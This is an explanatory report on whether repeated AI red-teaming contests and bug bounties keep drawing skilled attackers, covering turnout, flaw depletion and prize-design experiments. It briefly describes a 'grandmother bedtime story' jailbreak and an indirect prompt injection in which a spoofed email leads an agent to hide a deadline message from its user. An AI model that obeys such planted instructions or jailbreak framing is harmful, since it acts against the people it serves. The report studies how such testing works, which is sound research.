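# Do repeated prize contests for finding AI vulnerabilities keep attracting effective participants?

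## What repeated vulnerability contests are and how to tell whether they still work

In a red-teaming contest, people compete for prizes by attacking an AI system to expose its flaws during a set period. The name comes from security work, where a red team plays the adversary. Software companies have for years run similar programmes called bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. AI developers now use both, and since 2024 some organisers have held repeated contests on successive generations of models.

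A security test with fixed questions becomes outdated because real attackers keep looking for new methods and tailor them to each target. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI (the AI-testing centre at the US standards agency NIST), gives this as the reason for bringing in human competitors. A repeated contest meets that need only if capable people keep entering and keep finding previously unreported flaws. If either stops, an organiser's summary shows a smaller number than last time, so readers can't tell which problem occurred.

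### One-off contests, waves, series and standing bounties

The simplest format is the one-off contest. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* (Weedon, 2025) describes one that OpenAI ran in August 2025 through Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. OpenAI offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in two models that it had just released for anyone to download. A one-off contest can attract many participants, but it cannot show whether they would return.

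Some contests release their tasks in waves. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan, and according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), its organisers added new tasks in each of four weeks. A round means one complete contest, so all four waves count as one round. Someone who gives up in week three may well enter the next contest.

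A recurring contest has several rounds, so it is the only contest format that can show directly who returns. After the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, also on Gray Swan's platform, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) announced in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that they would try to hold it regularly, with new scenarios and the latest models each time. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. Six rounds in under a year is a fast schedule for volunteers with other jobs.

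A standing bug bounty has no rounds. Researchers join and leave when they like, and the terms change while the programme is running. OpenAI's security bounty opened in April 2023 and had paid for 409 vulnerabilities by March 2026, when the company added a second programme for abuse and safety risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI has since raised its top payout to that amount.

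Organisers mix these formats. Gray Swan held its first contest as a single event in autumn 2024, which led it to build a permanent platform. The company now also sets weekly challenges between the big prize contests. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* advertises these challenges as training for the contests.

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually provide money and models, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute sponsor and judge, and a company hosts the contest. Security firms also run their own contests, such as CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026), with $100,000 in prizes. A developer wants attacks on its own models, while a government institute also wants to compare models across developers. Gray Swan trains an automated attacker on techniques from its contests and uses it to test models for paying clients, including Reflection. Because these parties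 have different aims, a round that finds few new weaknesses can still be worth its cost to one of them.

### What counts as a flaw

In ordinary software, a flaw usually sits in a particular piece of code or configuration. The same steps trigger it each time, and a patch fixes it. Flaws are manageable to count because separate reports can be traced to the same defect. Google's reviewers, for instance, link product bugs that share an underlying problem, and Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) count each linked group once in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*.

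A flaw in a language model is a way of getting it to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, or to break rules it was trained to follow, rather than a faulty line of code. The result often depends partly on chance, so the same input may work once and fail the next time. To account for this, OpenAI's safety bounty requires the behaviour to recur in at least half of the tries, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026). Bounty submissions must also point to a definite remedy, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. Both rules are based on the idea of a software bug, and they exclude much of what contest entrants find.

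Jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give output its safeguards are meant to block, are the largest omission from OpenAI's public safety bounty. OpenAI runs separate private campaigns for some of them. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge* describes a well-known example in which the user asks for bomb-making instructions as a bedtime story like those a grandmother used to tell. Some jailbreaks work for a single request, and universal jailbreaks work across many.

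In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker other than the user hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent then acts against the user. In one scenario from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. A spoofed marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline.

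Contests judge attacks differently, so an attack that passes in one might not pass in another. In most scenarios of the contest just described, a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a separate AI judge scored the agent's visible reply from 0 to 10 on points such as whether it gave the attack away. The attack had to score above 7 on every point. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge used automated judges for the first ruling and human experts for appeals. Under the rules of the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, from the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, three human judges vote on each entry.

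An attack success rate depends on whether successes are divided by all attempts or only by those submitted for a ruling. Entrants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena could try an attack, look at the response, and request a ruling only when they liked the result. Dziemian and colleagues report 271,588 attempts, 67,634 requests for a ruling and 8,648 successes, which is a success rate of 3.2 per cent of attempts or 12.8 per cent of rulings. The rate is usually defined as successful attacks divided by all attempts, which gives the lower figure.

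Novel findings are the hardest thing to count. Dziemian and colleagues discarded an attack as a duplicate only if its text exactly matched another against the same model in the same scenario, so two attacks that differed by a comma counted separately. Their 8,648 successful attacks covered at most 533 model-scenario pairs, and some attack templates worked in as many as 21 of the 41 scenarios. The contest found thousands of flaws if each distinct text counts as one, hundreds if each model-scenario pair does, and far fewer if attacks that exploit the same weakness are grouped together. Weedon raises a related problem with OpenAI's Kaggle contest, which paid only for novel findings but did not make clear what was already known.

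### Turnout, retention and yield

Turnout is the number of people who make at least one attempt in a round. It is smaller than the number who register, and usually far smaller than the community around a contest. For example, Gray Swan's channel on the chat service Discord has about 15,000 members (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), while the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had 464 participants.

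Retention is the share of one round's participants who take part in a later round, and attrition is the share who do not. Turnout alone is not enough to calculate either. If 1,000 people enter one round and 600 enter the next, retention could be anywhere from zero, if all 600 are newcomers, to 60 per cent, if none are. Measuring retention requires records that follow the same people from round to round.

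Yield is the number of distinct, valid flaws that participants find, in total or per participant, attempt or prize dollar. It can fall because effective people leave, or because earlier entrants have already found the easy flaws and those who remain find less for the same work, which is called depletion. Better prizes or friendlier rules may bring people back, but they do little about depletion, which requires new scenarios or a new model.

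A piece of bookkeeping helps to keep these apart:

distinct flaws = participants × attempts each × success rate × share of successes that are new

This holds by arithmetic in every round, provided that each term is an average over the whole round, because the intermediate totals cancel. The invented figures below illustrate this. The first two columns describe a series in which several things change, and the other two show alternative second rounds in which only one thing has changed.

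| | Round one | Round two | Round two, people leave | Round two, flaws run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 | 600 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Attempts each | 100 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Success rate | 2% | 1.5% | 2% | 2% |
| Share new | 10% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Distinct flaws | 200 | 135 | 100 | 100 |

Between rounds one and two, turnout fell by 40 per cent but findings fell by only 32.5 per cent. The remaining entrants made more attempts each, so yield per participant rose from 0.20 flaws to 0.225 even though yield per attempt fell by a quarter, and an organiser could truthfully publish either figure. The total halves to 100 in both of the last two columns, in the first because half the participants have left and in the second because entrants keep rediscovering flaws found in round one.

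Real contest series will rarely be this easy to interpret. If the developer repairs the flaws from round one, entrants who try the old attacks will fail, and depletion will then show up as a lower success rate. The success rate would also fall if the best attackers had left. Averages can also hide the influence of a few people. Dziemian and colleagues caution that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 people in round one had found 100 of the 200 flaws. If those 20 stayed away, turnout would drop by 2 per cent and yield by half. Retaining the small group of top performers therefore matters most to a sponsor.

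### Why a falling count is hard to read

The identity shows which term changed, but not why. Organisers commonly change the models, the scoring or the prize money between rounds, and any of these changes can alter the count even if the number and skill of the attackers stay the same.

A contest's overall success rate depends heavily on which models are attacked. In the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the same participants succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a simpler, hypothetical contest, one model gives way to 3.5 per cent of attempts and another to 0.5 per cent. If entrants divide their attempts equally, the overall rate is 2 per cent. If only a third of attempts go to the weaker model in the next round, the rate drops to 1.5 per cent. This is the same fall as in the invented example, although neither model became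 safer and no attacker became worse. A series that adds the latest models every round, as this one is meant to, will constantly face such shifts. New models are also the obvious remedy for depletion, but adding them to keep a series productive makes its rounds harder to compare.

Changes in scoring can also shift the observed success rate between rounds. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if both accurately measure the same underlying quantity. They liken the common failure to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Judging errors are a particular problem for contests, where true success is rare. In the paper's formula, the observed rate equals the true rate times the share of real successes that the judge recognises, plus the rate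 of failed attacks times the share of them that the judge wrongly accepts. If the true rate is 1.5 per cent and the judge catches every real success but also passes one failure in 200, the observed rate is about 2 per cent. If the organiser corrected that error before round two, the observed rate would fall to 1.5 per cent even if the true rate stayed the same.

Results also depend on whether the organiser counts how often attacks succeed or whether any attack succeeds at all. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an input with a 1 per cent chance of working on each try has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both measures for Gray Swan's automated attacker. In several areas, including cyber offence and prompt injection, single attempts rarely worked, but persistent search succeeded in most scenarios. A system can therefore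 have a low attack success rate in a contest even if a patient attacker can nearly always break it.

Prize money mainly affects how many people enter and how long they stay. The first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had a pool of $40,000, and Kahn reports $300,000 for the contest on the same theme that Gray Swan opened in October 2026, so a rise in findings between the two would be weak evidence of a change in the models. Pools can also grow during a contest. Gray Swan (2025) announced an increase for the Agent Red Teaming Challenge a few days before it closed. The payment rule probably matters as well, because entrants have a reason to reuse one template everywhere if the prize is for total breaks, but to look for something else if it is for the first break.

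A falling count could also mean that the models have become harder to attack. Gray Swan passes the attacks on to the developers, who can train their models to resist them. If the training works, participants find fewer attacks in the next round. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that developers have made their models substantially more robust since 2024. He also said that attacks now take more technical expertise, and that fewer people are both able and willing to attempt them. He has an interest in how people see the contests, and he gave no figures for the drop in participants. But if he is right, safer models and a smaller pool of participants are both lowering the count.

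When the best attackers leave a contest, it finds fewer vulnerabilities, and a low count also becomes weaker evidence that the system is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a measured rate of harm depends on the test procedure as well as the model, and that finding nothing is informative only if the procedure would have succeeded against an unsafe system. In Kaur's illustration, a crowd would break 90 per cent of unsafe systems and 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones. If that crowd finds nothing, the odds that the system is safe rise ninefold. If the best attackers left and the crowd would then break only 30 per cent of unsafe systems, but still 10 per cent of acceptably safe ones, finding nothing would raise the odds by a factor of only about 1.3.

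To separate these explanations, an organiser could keep one old model and one unchanged judge in every round, and track returning entrants by name or account. If the same people did as well as ever against the old model but worse against the new ones, the new models would be the more likely cause. Attacks on an old model circulate and anyone can copy them, so only successes unlike the earlier ones should count.

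## What theory predicts about returning participants and remaining flaws

Economists have modelled why people enter contests, and security researchers have modelled how bugs become harder to find. Most of this work is about product ideas, programming problems and ordinary software, so some of its assumptions fit AI red-teaming badly. But it gives separate reasons to expect participants to leave and flaws to run out, and each reason would show up differently in a contest's records.

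### The decision to return

A person has reason to enter another round when the expected prize money, plus the value they place on learning, reputation and enjoyment, exceeds the value of their time. In a bug bounty, the expected money per hour is the reward times the expected number of accepted reports per hour. Someone who wins a $500 bounty every 10 hours earns $50 an hour. If half of their reports start to duplicate earlier ones and earn nothing, the same work pays $25 an hour, and the reward must double to $1,000 to restore the old rate.

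Whether the person leaves at $25 depends on the other terms. Take two people who each value their time at $45 an hour. One cares only about the money and leaves. The other also values the practice and the company of other participants at $25 an hour, so still gets $50 in total and stays. A fall in pay therefore changes who takes part as well as how many. The most skilled attackers could be more or less likely to leave than others, because they find more per hour but can also earn more elsewhere, in some cases from the flaw itself. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a company that sets a reward for hackers who might otherwise exploit what they find.

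Non-cash rewards can be large. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve set problems. Only about a third of its regular algorithm contests offered cash, and its executives noticed little difference in performance between those and the rest. Rankings were public, and companies such as Google and Microsoft encouraged some job applicants to get one. This evidence comes from people who had already chosen to compete, so it's weaker on whether they would keep entering without cash. Later good rankings probably also help a career less than the first.

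Learning a new target takes time as well, but *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) points out that a tester only has to do it once. If learning takes 20 hours and each round then takes 10 hours and pays $500, a person who enters one round earns about $17 an hour, and a person who enters five earns about $36. Someone who already knows the target earns $50 an hour in each further round. Veterans should therefore be easier to keep than newcomers are to recruit. The paper recommends that a sponsor commit in advance to a minimum period or a minimum total payout, so that testers can expect to earn enough to justify the time they spend learning. In an AI contest, a new model removes part of the veterans' advantage, and how much depends on whether old methods still work.

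Contest records usually omit people who considered entering but didn't. To include them in a study of 181 contests for advertising ideas, Kireyev (2019, *Markets for Ideas*) counted someone as a likely non-entrant if they had been active in the past three months and had viewed the contest page more than once without submitting anything. This gave 9,732 decisions to stay out, compared with 35,011 entries. In his model, each person chooses how many ideas to submit, including none, by weighing expected returns against costs. Kireyev also cites a standard result that when skill is uneven, people with little chance of winning give up, so the favourites face less competition and try less hard. If so, a series in which the same few people always win could get less effort from both the favourites and the other participants.

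### How the easy flaws run out

Yield can fall even if everybody returns, because some flaws are harder to find than others. For example, a system might have 10 easy flaws and 90 hard ones. In each round, the crowd as a whole might have a 0.5 chance of finding each remaining easy flaw and a 0.02 chance of finding each remaining hard one. Once somebody reports a flaw, it no longer counts as new.

| Expected number | Round one | Round two | Round three |
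|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws left at the start | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard flaws left at the start | 90 | 88.2 | 86.4 |
| Easy flaws found | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Hard flaws found | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| All flaws found | 6.8 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

The number of flaws found per round falls by more than half in three rounds, although the crowd has neither shrunk nor lost skill. Nearly all of the drop is in easy flaws. By round ten the crowd would find about 1.5 flaws per round, almost all of them hard, and about 75 hard flaws would remain. A system can therefore still have most of its original flaws when the count is low and steady.

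Suppose half of the searchers leave after round one. If the two halves were equally good and searched independently, each had about a 0.29 chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 0.01 chance of finding any given hard one. Round two then yields about 2.35 flaws instead of 4.3. The loss is slightly less than half because those who left would sometimes have found the same flaws as those who stayed. Depletion alone would have lowered the count from 6.8 to 4.3, so departures explain only part of the drop to 2.35 that an organiser would see.

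As flaws are depleted, participants also earn less per hour, which gives them a reason to leave. If the crowd spends 68 hours per round and each new flaw pays $500, average earnings fall from $50 an hour in round one to $31 in round two and $22 in round three. To keep earnings at $50 an hour, the sponsor would have to raise the reward to about $800 in round two and about $1,140 in round three. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) fit a related model to bug bounty records in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* In their model, the probability that a researcher finds another flaw falls by a constant factor with each find.

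A new model or set of scenarios can add new flaws to find. If a new model adds eight easy flaws before round three and leaves the old ones in place, the expected count for that round rises from 3.0 to 7.0, slightly more than in round one, without the organiser raising the reward or recruiting anyone. Ozment describes the same pattern in ordinary software, where testers have to work harder for each bug while the environment stays constant, but reports often surge after release, when customers use the product in ways the testers had not tried.

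But a refill leads to many new finds only if it includes easy flaws. If the developer has trained the new model against everything that worked before, the model might have 100 hard flaws and no easy ones, and the same crowd would find only two in the first round. New scenarios can also raise the count without exposing new flaws, since an entrant can sometimes reuse an old attack template and score again.

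### Estimating what remains

Nobody running a real contest knows how many flaws there are, but duplicate reports contain some information about it. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the flaws that appear in exactly one report:

chance that the next valid report is new ≈ flaws reported once ÷ all valid reports

If a contest has received 200 valid reports and 20 flaws appear only once among them, the estimated chance that the next valid report describes a new flaw is 20 out of 200, or 10 per cent. This is because a report picked at random from the 200 has exactly a 10 per cent chance of describing a flaw that appears in none of the other 199, and the next report should have about the same chance of describing a flaw that appears in none of the reports before it.

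This probability doesn't give the number of flaws left. The same 10 per cent could come from five unseen flaws that each account for 2 per cent of reports, or from 1,000 that each account for 0.01 per cent. The difference matters to a sponsor because in the first case a little more searching would find nearly all the remaining flaws.

The estimate assumes that reports are independent draws from a fixed set of flaws, and that each flaw's chance of turning up stays the same. It also assumes that the organiser records every duplicate and groups reports consistently. Contests fit these assumptions poorly. When entrants copy a shared template that works, the duplicates lower the estimate even if other methods remain untried. A new technique can expose a batch of flaws that nobody was looking for, so the chance of a new find jumps suddenly, with no sign of it in earlier reports. Patches and model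 updates also change the set of flaws.

Prize rules can also inflate the estimate. If only the first report of a flaw earns money, entrants have little reason to send in duplicates. If they had held back 100 duplicates in the example, the organiser would have seen 100 reports and at least 20 flaws reported once, and the estimate would have been 20 per cent or more. Entrants who can see what others have already claimed may avoid those flaws. Nearly every report would then describe a new flaw, and the estimate would stay high until there were no more flaws to find.

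The rule for grouping attacks may matter most for AI systems. If any change of wording makes an attack count as new, almost every attack will appear only once, and the estimate will be close to 100 per cent even if few underlying weaknesses remain. The estimate is probably most useful for a standing bounty on a fixed model, where reviewers group reports by cause and log every duplicate.

### What happens when more people enter

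Adding entrants to a contest makes each one less likely to win and so gives each less reason to try, but the best of many independent attempts is likely to be better than the best of a few. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models both effects. Earlier economists had focused on the loss of effort and advised sponsors to restrict entry, in some cases to two contestants.

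Terwiesch and Xu distinguish projects by what determines the quality of a solution. In some projects it is expertise, while in ideation projects the sponsor's unpredictable taste matters. In trial-and-error projects, a contestant makes many attempts, sees how each turns out, and submits the best. Red-teaming is closest to trial and error, since an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked before submitting it for judging. The fit is imperfect because Terwiesch and Xu assume that contestants learn nothing from one attempt to the next, but attackers plainly learn from theirs.

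With equally able contestants and a single prize, the trial-and-error case has a simple solution. For n entrants:

attempts by each entrant = prize × (n − 1) ÷ (n² × cost per attempt)

Each participant's expected profit, before any fixed cost of taking part, is the prize divided by n². The figures below are for a $10,000 prize and a cost of $10 per attempt.

| Entrants | Attempts each | Attempts in total | Expected profit each, before fixed cost |
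|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | $2,500 |
| 10 | 90 | 900 | $100 |
| 20 | 47.5 | 950 | $25 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 990 | $1 |

Each person makes fewer attempts as the field grows, but the total keeps rising, so a sponsor who wants the best solution should let everyone in. The gain from adding entrants soon becomes small, because together they will not spend more on attempts than the prize is worth, which caps the total at 1,000 attempts. Each entrant's expected profit falls much faster than their number of attempts. If taking part costs each person $25 before the first attempt, the contest can support at most 20 entrants, and the sponsor would have to quadruple the prize to support 40.

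Real contests attract far more people than this. If the 464 entrants in the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena had been equally skilled and had competed for its $40,000 pool as a single prize, the formula would give each an expected profit of about 19 cents. Their skill varied, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many entered for reasons other than money or overrated their chances. People who enjoy the work may return even without a prize, but those who overrated their chances may stop entering once they learn how low their chances are.

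Terwiesch and Xu concluded that in expertise projects, every contestant would try less hard as the field grew. Körpeoğlu and Cho, in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, found a mistake in that derivation. A larger field lowers each person's chance of winning, but it also raises the expected standard of the runner-up, so a strong contestant has to do more to stay ahead. In the corrected model, the strongest contestants may increase their effort while those in the middle reduce theirs. A larger field could therefore help a sponsor who depends on a few excellent attackers, provided that the newcomers are good enough to compete with them.

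Boudreau and colleagues tested the two effects on TopCoder's records from 2001 to 2007. The platform divided several hundred entrants into virtual rooms of up to 20, and every room in a division worked on the same three problems for 75 minutes. People competed mainly against others in their own room. Room sizes varied, largely because entrants did not divide evenly and some did not show up, so the researchers could compare results on the same problem among people facing different numbers of rivals. They had 9,661 observations and adjusted for the skill of the people in each room.

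Each additional competitor lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, from a mean of 283. The top score fell by only 0.9 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero, but the effect varied with the kind of problem. Each extra competitor cut the top score by about 5.5 points on problems that drew on one field of knowledge, which usually had a standard approach, and raised it by about 2.2 points on problems that combined several fields, even though the average still fell.

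A newly released model is probably closer to the second kind of problem, since nobody yet knows which line of attack will work. After several rounds on similar models, the methods become familiar and extra entrants may add less. The TopCoder results support this only indirectly. Nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people, so they provide little evidence about the difference between 100 entrants and 1,000. Everyone also had the same 75 minutes, so lower effort meant less concentration, whereas a red-teamer can stop after an hour or skip the next round.

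The results also fit poorly with the claim that competition makes the strongest participants try harder. Each added competitor lowered scores near the top of the distribution by more points than scores near the bottom, although Boudreau and colleagues warn that the scoring scale might explain this, because scores cannot go below zero. Körpeoğlu and Cho cite a later TopCoder study in which the most able participants responded to competition with more effort.

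A red-teaming sponsor may have an aim that none of these models covers. Terwiesch and Xu consider sponsors who want the best solution, a high average, or some mixture of the two. A developer that wants to know whether anyone can build a universal jailbreak cares about the best attempt. But a developer that wants a list of different weaknesses to repair learns of only one from 50 excellent versions of the same attack, so a varied group of entrants is more useful to it than a large one.

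### A reward that rises until someone claims it

All the arrangements above require the sponsor to guess the right reward. Ozment develops a proposal by Stuart Schechter in which the reward would adjust automatically. It starts at a minimum and grows with time. The first person to report a new flaw receives the current amount, and the reward then drops back to the minimum. In Ozment's notation, R = R₀ + rt, where R₀ is the minimum, r the rate of increase and t the time since the last claim. With a minimum of $100 and an increase of $1 an hour, the reward reaches $436 after 14 days without a claim.

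Someone who finds a flaw can report it at once or wait for the reward to grow. Waiting another day would raise the reward from $436 to $460, but a rival might report the same flaw first and take the whole reward, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below about 5 per cent. When many people are searching, they report early and the sponsor pays little. If searchers leave, those who remain can safely wait, and the sponsor pays more for each flaw. Ozment therefore treats the scheme as an auction in which testers compete to sell to a single buyer, the sponsor.

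This rule is attractive for a repeated programme because it responds to both attrition and depletion. As the easy flaws are found, the reward rises until it covers the work of harder searching. If people have left for better-paid work, it rises until some return. Ozment would set the early rewards high to attract testers, who would then know the product and could search it with less effort later.

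An unclaimed reward is also a rough measure of security, since it suggests that finding a flaw costs at least that much. But an unclaimed reward, like a low count of flaws in a contest, means little unless capable people are still looking. Ozment concedes that the sponsor would not know how many testers were active, and he proposes giving testers a small benefit for registering in advance.

The scheme's incentives create other difficulties. Testers could agree to hold back reports until the price is high. A company could ask an accomplice to claim the reward for a bug it had planted, which would reset the price. Ozment wants an independent third party to verify reports and hold the money, but he doesn't claim this would solve every problem. The scheme also relies on different testers finding the same flaws. If they rarely did, testers could wait for a higher price without fear of losing a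 claim. A sponsor who counted every new wording as a new flaw would also pay repeatedly for one weakness.

### Predictions that data could check

If falling pay drives people away, the first to leave should be those whose accepted reports per hour have dropped furthest or who have the best-paid alternatives, and a higher reward should bring some of them back. Researchers can test the effect of higher rewards with Google's bounty records, which Wang and colleagues use to study how reports respond to pay. If enjoyment or reputation matters more, the same people should keep entering after their earnings fall, and should respond more to public rankings or interesting targets than to money.

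If easy flaws are running out, returning participants' new finds on an unchanged target should fall steeply at first and then level off, while a growing share of their valid reports would repeat flaws found in earlier rounds. Introducing a new model with easy flaws would raise their new finds again, even if the reward and turnout stayed the same. If new finds fell mainly because participants left, those who returned would find about as much as before, and fewer of them would report the same flaw within a round.

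The models differ most on how much damage attrition does. In the depletion example, where the remaining searchers work as hard as before, losing half the searchers cuts new finds by about 45 per cent. In Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error model, going from 20 entrants to 10 cuts total attempts by only about 5 per cent, because those who remain have better odds of winning and each make nearly twice as many attempts. Records of attempts per person before and after a drop in turnout would show which model is more accurate.

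## Randomised experiments on rewards across successive contests

Contest records can show who came back, but rarely whether prizes were the reason, because organisers choose prizes to suit each contest and people choose which contests to enter. In a randomised experiment, researchers assign prize schemes at random, so they can more confidently attribute later differences between the groups to the schemes. The experiments below concern product ideas, workplace suggestions, software and laboratory games. None involved security or AI, and only one followed people from one contest into another.

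### One large prize or twenty smaller ones

Hofstetter, Zhang and Herrmann, in *Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives*, tested how the prizes in one contest affect people's willingness to enter the next. They invited the same people to two consecutive idea contests. Half were offered a single winner-take-all prize, and the other half were offered the same total divided among the top 20.

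A secondary summary of the paper reports that 37 per cent of the winner-take-all group chose to take part again, compared with 50 per cent of the split-prize group.

In the first contest, the single large prize produced significantly better ideas, but in the second, the split-prize group had the better ideas. People who had won nothing the first time put in less effort and submitted fewer ideas, and winner-take-all leaves everyone but one person with nothing. On these results, a sponsor should offer one large prize for a single contest but divide the money when planning a series.

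The summary omits the number of people in each group, so readers can't tell how precise the 13-point gap is. With 110 people per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about zero to 26 points, and with 500, from about 7 to 19. The summary also omits how much the ideas differed in quality, so a sponsor can't weigh the quality lost in the first contest against the quality gained in the second.

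Hofstetter and colleagues explain the result with cognitive evaluation theory, which describes how rewards affect motivation. Winning a prize shows people that they are good at the task, which makes them enjoy it more, and they argue that this feeling can last into the next contest. The experiment's design supports this explanation only in part, because it assigned prize schemes at random but presumably chose winners by the quality of their ideas. Winners probably had more skill or interest to begin with, and might have returned more often even without a prize.

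By a rough calculation, winning itself could explain nearly the whole gap in a group of 100, but only 2.4 points of it in a group of 500. The split scheme created 19 more winners than winner-take-all, and if all 19 came back, instead of 37 per cent of them, the second contest would gain about 12 people. In the larger group, most of the gap would have to come from people who had won nothing but liked their chances better with 20 prizes on offer, assuming that each group kept its scheme for the second contest. A sponsor would have to split the money in the earlier contest if past winnings bring people back, but announce a split for the next one if better odds do.

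*Successive Open Innovation Contests and Incentives* reports that offering more prizes improved both the best idea and the average idea in later contests. The size of the returning crowd can't explain all of this improvement, because a larger crowd is likely to produce a better best idea but doesn't by itself raise the average. The paper attributes the improvement to high performers returning in greater numbers and working harder. It also found a similar tendency to drop out in records from a real idea platform.

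Two contests cannot show what happens over a longer series. If the same return rates applied each time, about 51 of 1,000 original entrants would remain by the fourth contest under winner-take-all and 125 under split prizes. In practice, losses should slow down because people who have already returned once are probably keener than average, and the difference between the schemes could then grow or shrink. An experiment with three or more contests could measure this, but none described here had more than two.

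Laboratory researchers have observed effort over more repetitions than that, but within a single contest. Mago studied best-of-three contests, in which a player needs two wins to win the prize. Players put in significantly more effort than theory predicted, and differed widely from one another. But each player's later choices depended on the score so far, whereas in a new red-teaming round everyone starts level and has to decide whether to enter.

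### Why a single prize can produce more novel work

Winner-take-all has one advantage that a sponsor might want to keep. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2020), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran a weekend software contest in Mexico with the life sciences company Thermo Fisher Scientific. Entrants had 54 hours to propose a way for small clinics and laboratories to share expensive equipment. Of the 184 people who signed up, 93 worked alone and 91 formed 39 teams. The researchers then randomly assigned the individuals and teams to compete either for a single prize of $15,000 or for ten prizes totalling the same amount, with $6,000 for first place and $600 for each place from fifth to tenth.

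About a third of participants in each group submitted something, so the winner-take-all prize didn't make people who had signed up more likely to give up. Judges who did not know which scheme an entrant faced gave the two groups similar overall scores, but rated the winner-take-all entries as significantly more novel. That gain came from the teams, while people working alone did about the same under either scheme.

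These results come from only about 44 submissions, roughly 22 in each group, because about a third of the 132 individual and team entrants submitted. With ten prizes among 22 submissions, nearly half won something, a far higher share than in a contest with 20 prizes and several hundred entrants. Participants also learned the prize scheme only after registering, so the experiment can't show whether a single prize would have discouraged people from entering.

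A single prize encourages novelty because it can make an unfamiliar approach pay more on average than a familiar one. Suppose that a familiar approach always finishes fourth, and an unfamiliar one comes first a tenth of the time but otherwise wins nothing. With the ten prizes in this contest, the familiar approach earns $900 and the unfamiliar one earns $600 on average. If only first place pays, the familiar approach earns nothing and the unfamiliar one earns $1,500 on average.

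*Grind or Gamble?* (Andersson, Holm and Wengström, 2016) reports a laboratory contest in which participants could pay to raise their average performance, to make it more variable, or both. Under winner-take-all, they spent substantial amounts on variability. A scheme with three levels of prize controlled both kinds of spending, but imperfectly, and participants were slow to change their behaviour. If entrants in AI vulnerability contests are similarly slow to adjust, a sponsor who changes the prizes for one round may not see the full effect in that round.

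In repeated vulnerability contests, a single prize may encourage people to try new methods of attack, which become more valuable as the familiar ones run out. But it also leaves nearly all participants unpaid, and those people are less likely to come back.

### Whether rewards attract worse entries

A reward could raise turnout and still be a poor investment if it mainly attracted people with little to offer. Blasco, Jung and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Incentives for public goods inside organizations*, using a contest for improvement ideas at the heart centre of Massachusetts General Hospital. They sent 1,237 doctors, nurses, technicians and administrators one of four emails, chosen at random. One email mentioned the chance to win an iPad mini, and another mentioned up to $20,000 to carry out the proposed project. The other two mentioned no reward. One of these appealed to staff to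 improve patient care, and the other to improve the workplace.

The contest produced 118 proposals, and staff gave them more than 12,000 ratings. The iPad email, which offered a small personal reward, increased participation without lowering the quality of the proposals. The funding email offered a much larger sum, but people could spend it only on more work. Blasco and colleagues estimate that sending everyone the iPad email would have brought in more than three times as many proposals as sending everyone the funding email. They suggest that the extra work and responsibility of running a project may have put people off.

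The additional entrants were as good as the rest, which is encouraging for a red-teaming sponsor. But they were hospital staff, who already knew the organisation they were trying to improve. Newcomers to AI red-teaming might have no comparable knowledge, so a prize that draws in the public could still lower the average quality of entrants.

### What happened when a company withdrew its rewards

Sponsors may also worry that people who get used to prizes will refuse to take part once the money stops. *A Field Experiment in Motivating Employee Ideas* (Gibbs, Neckermann and Siemroth) examined what happened after an employer ended a reward scheme. HCL Technologies, an Indian outsourcing company, had an online portal where staff could suggest improvements. It selected 19 teams with more than 11,000 employees in total and randomly assigned some of them to receive rewards for good ideas. Each team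 worked for one client and employees rarely moved between teams, so the unrewarded teams had little contact with the scheme.

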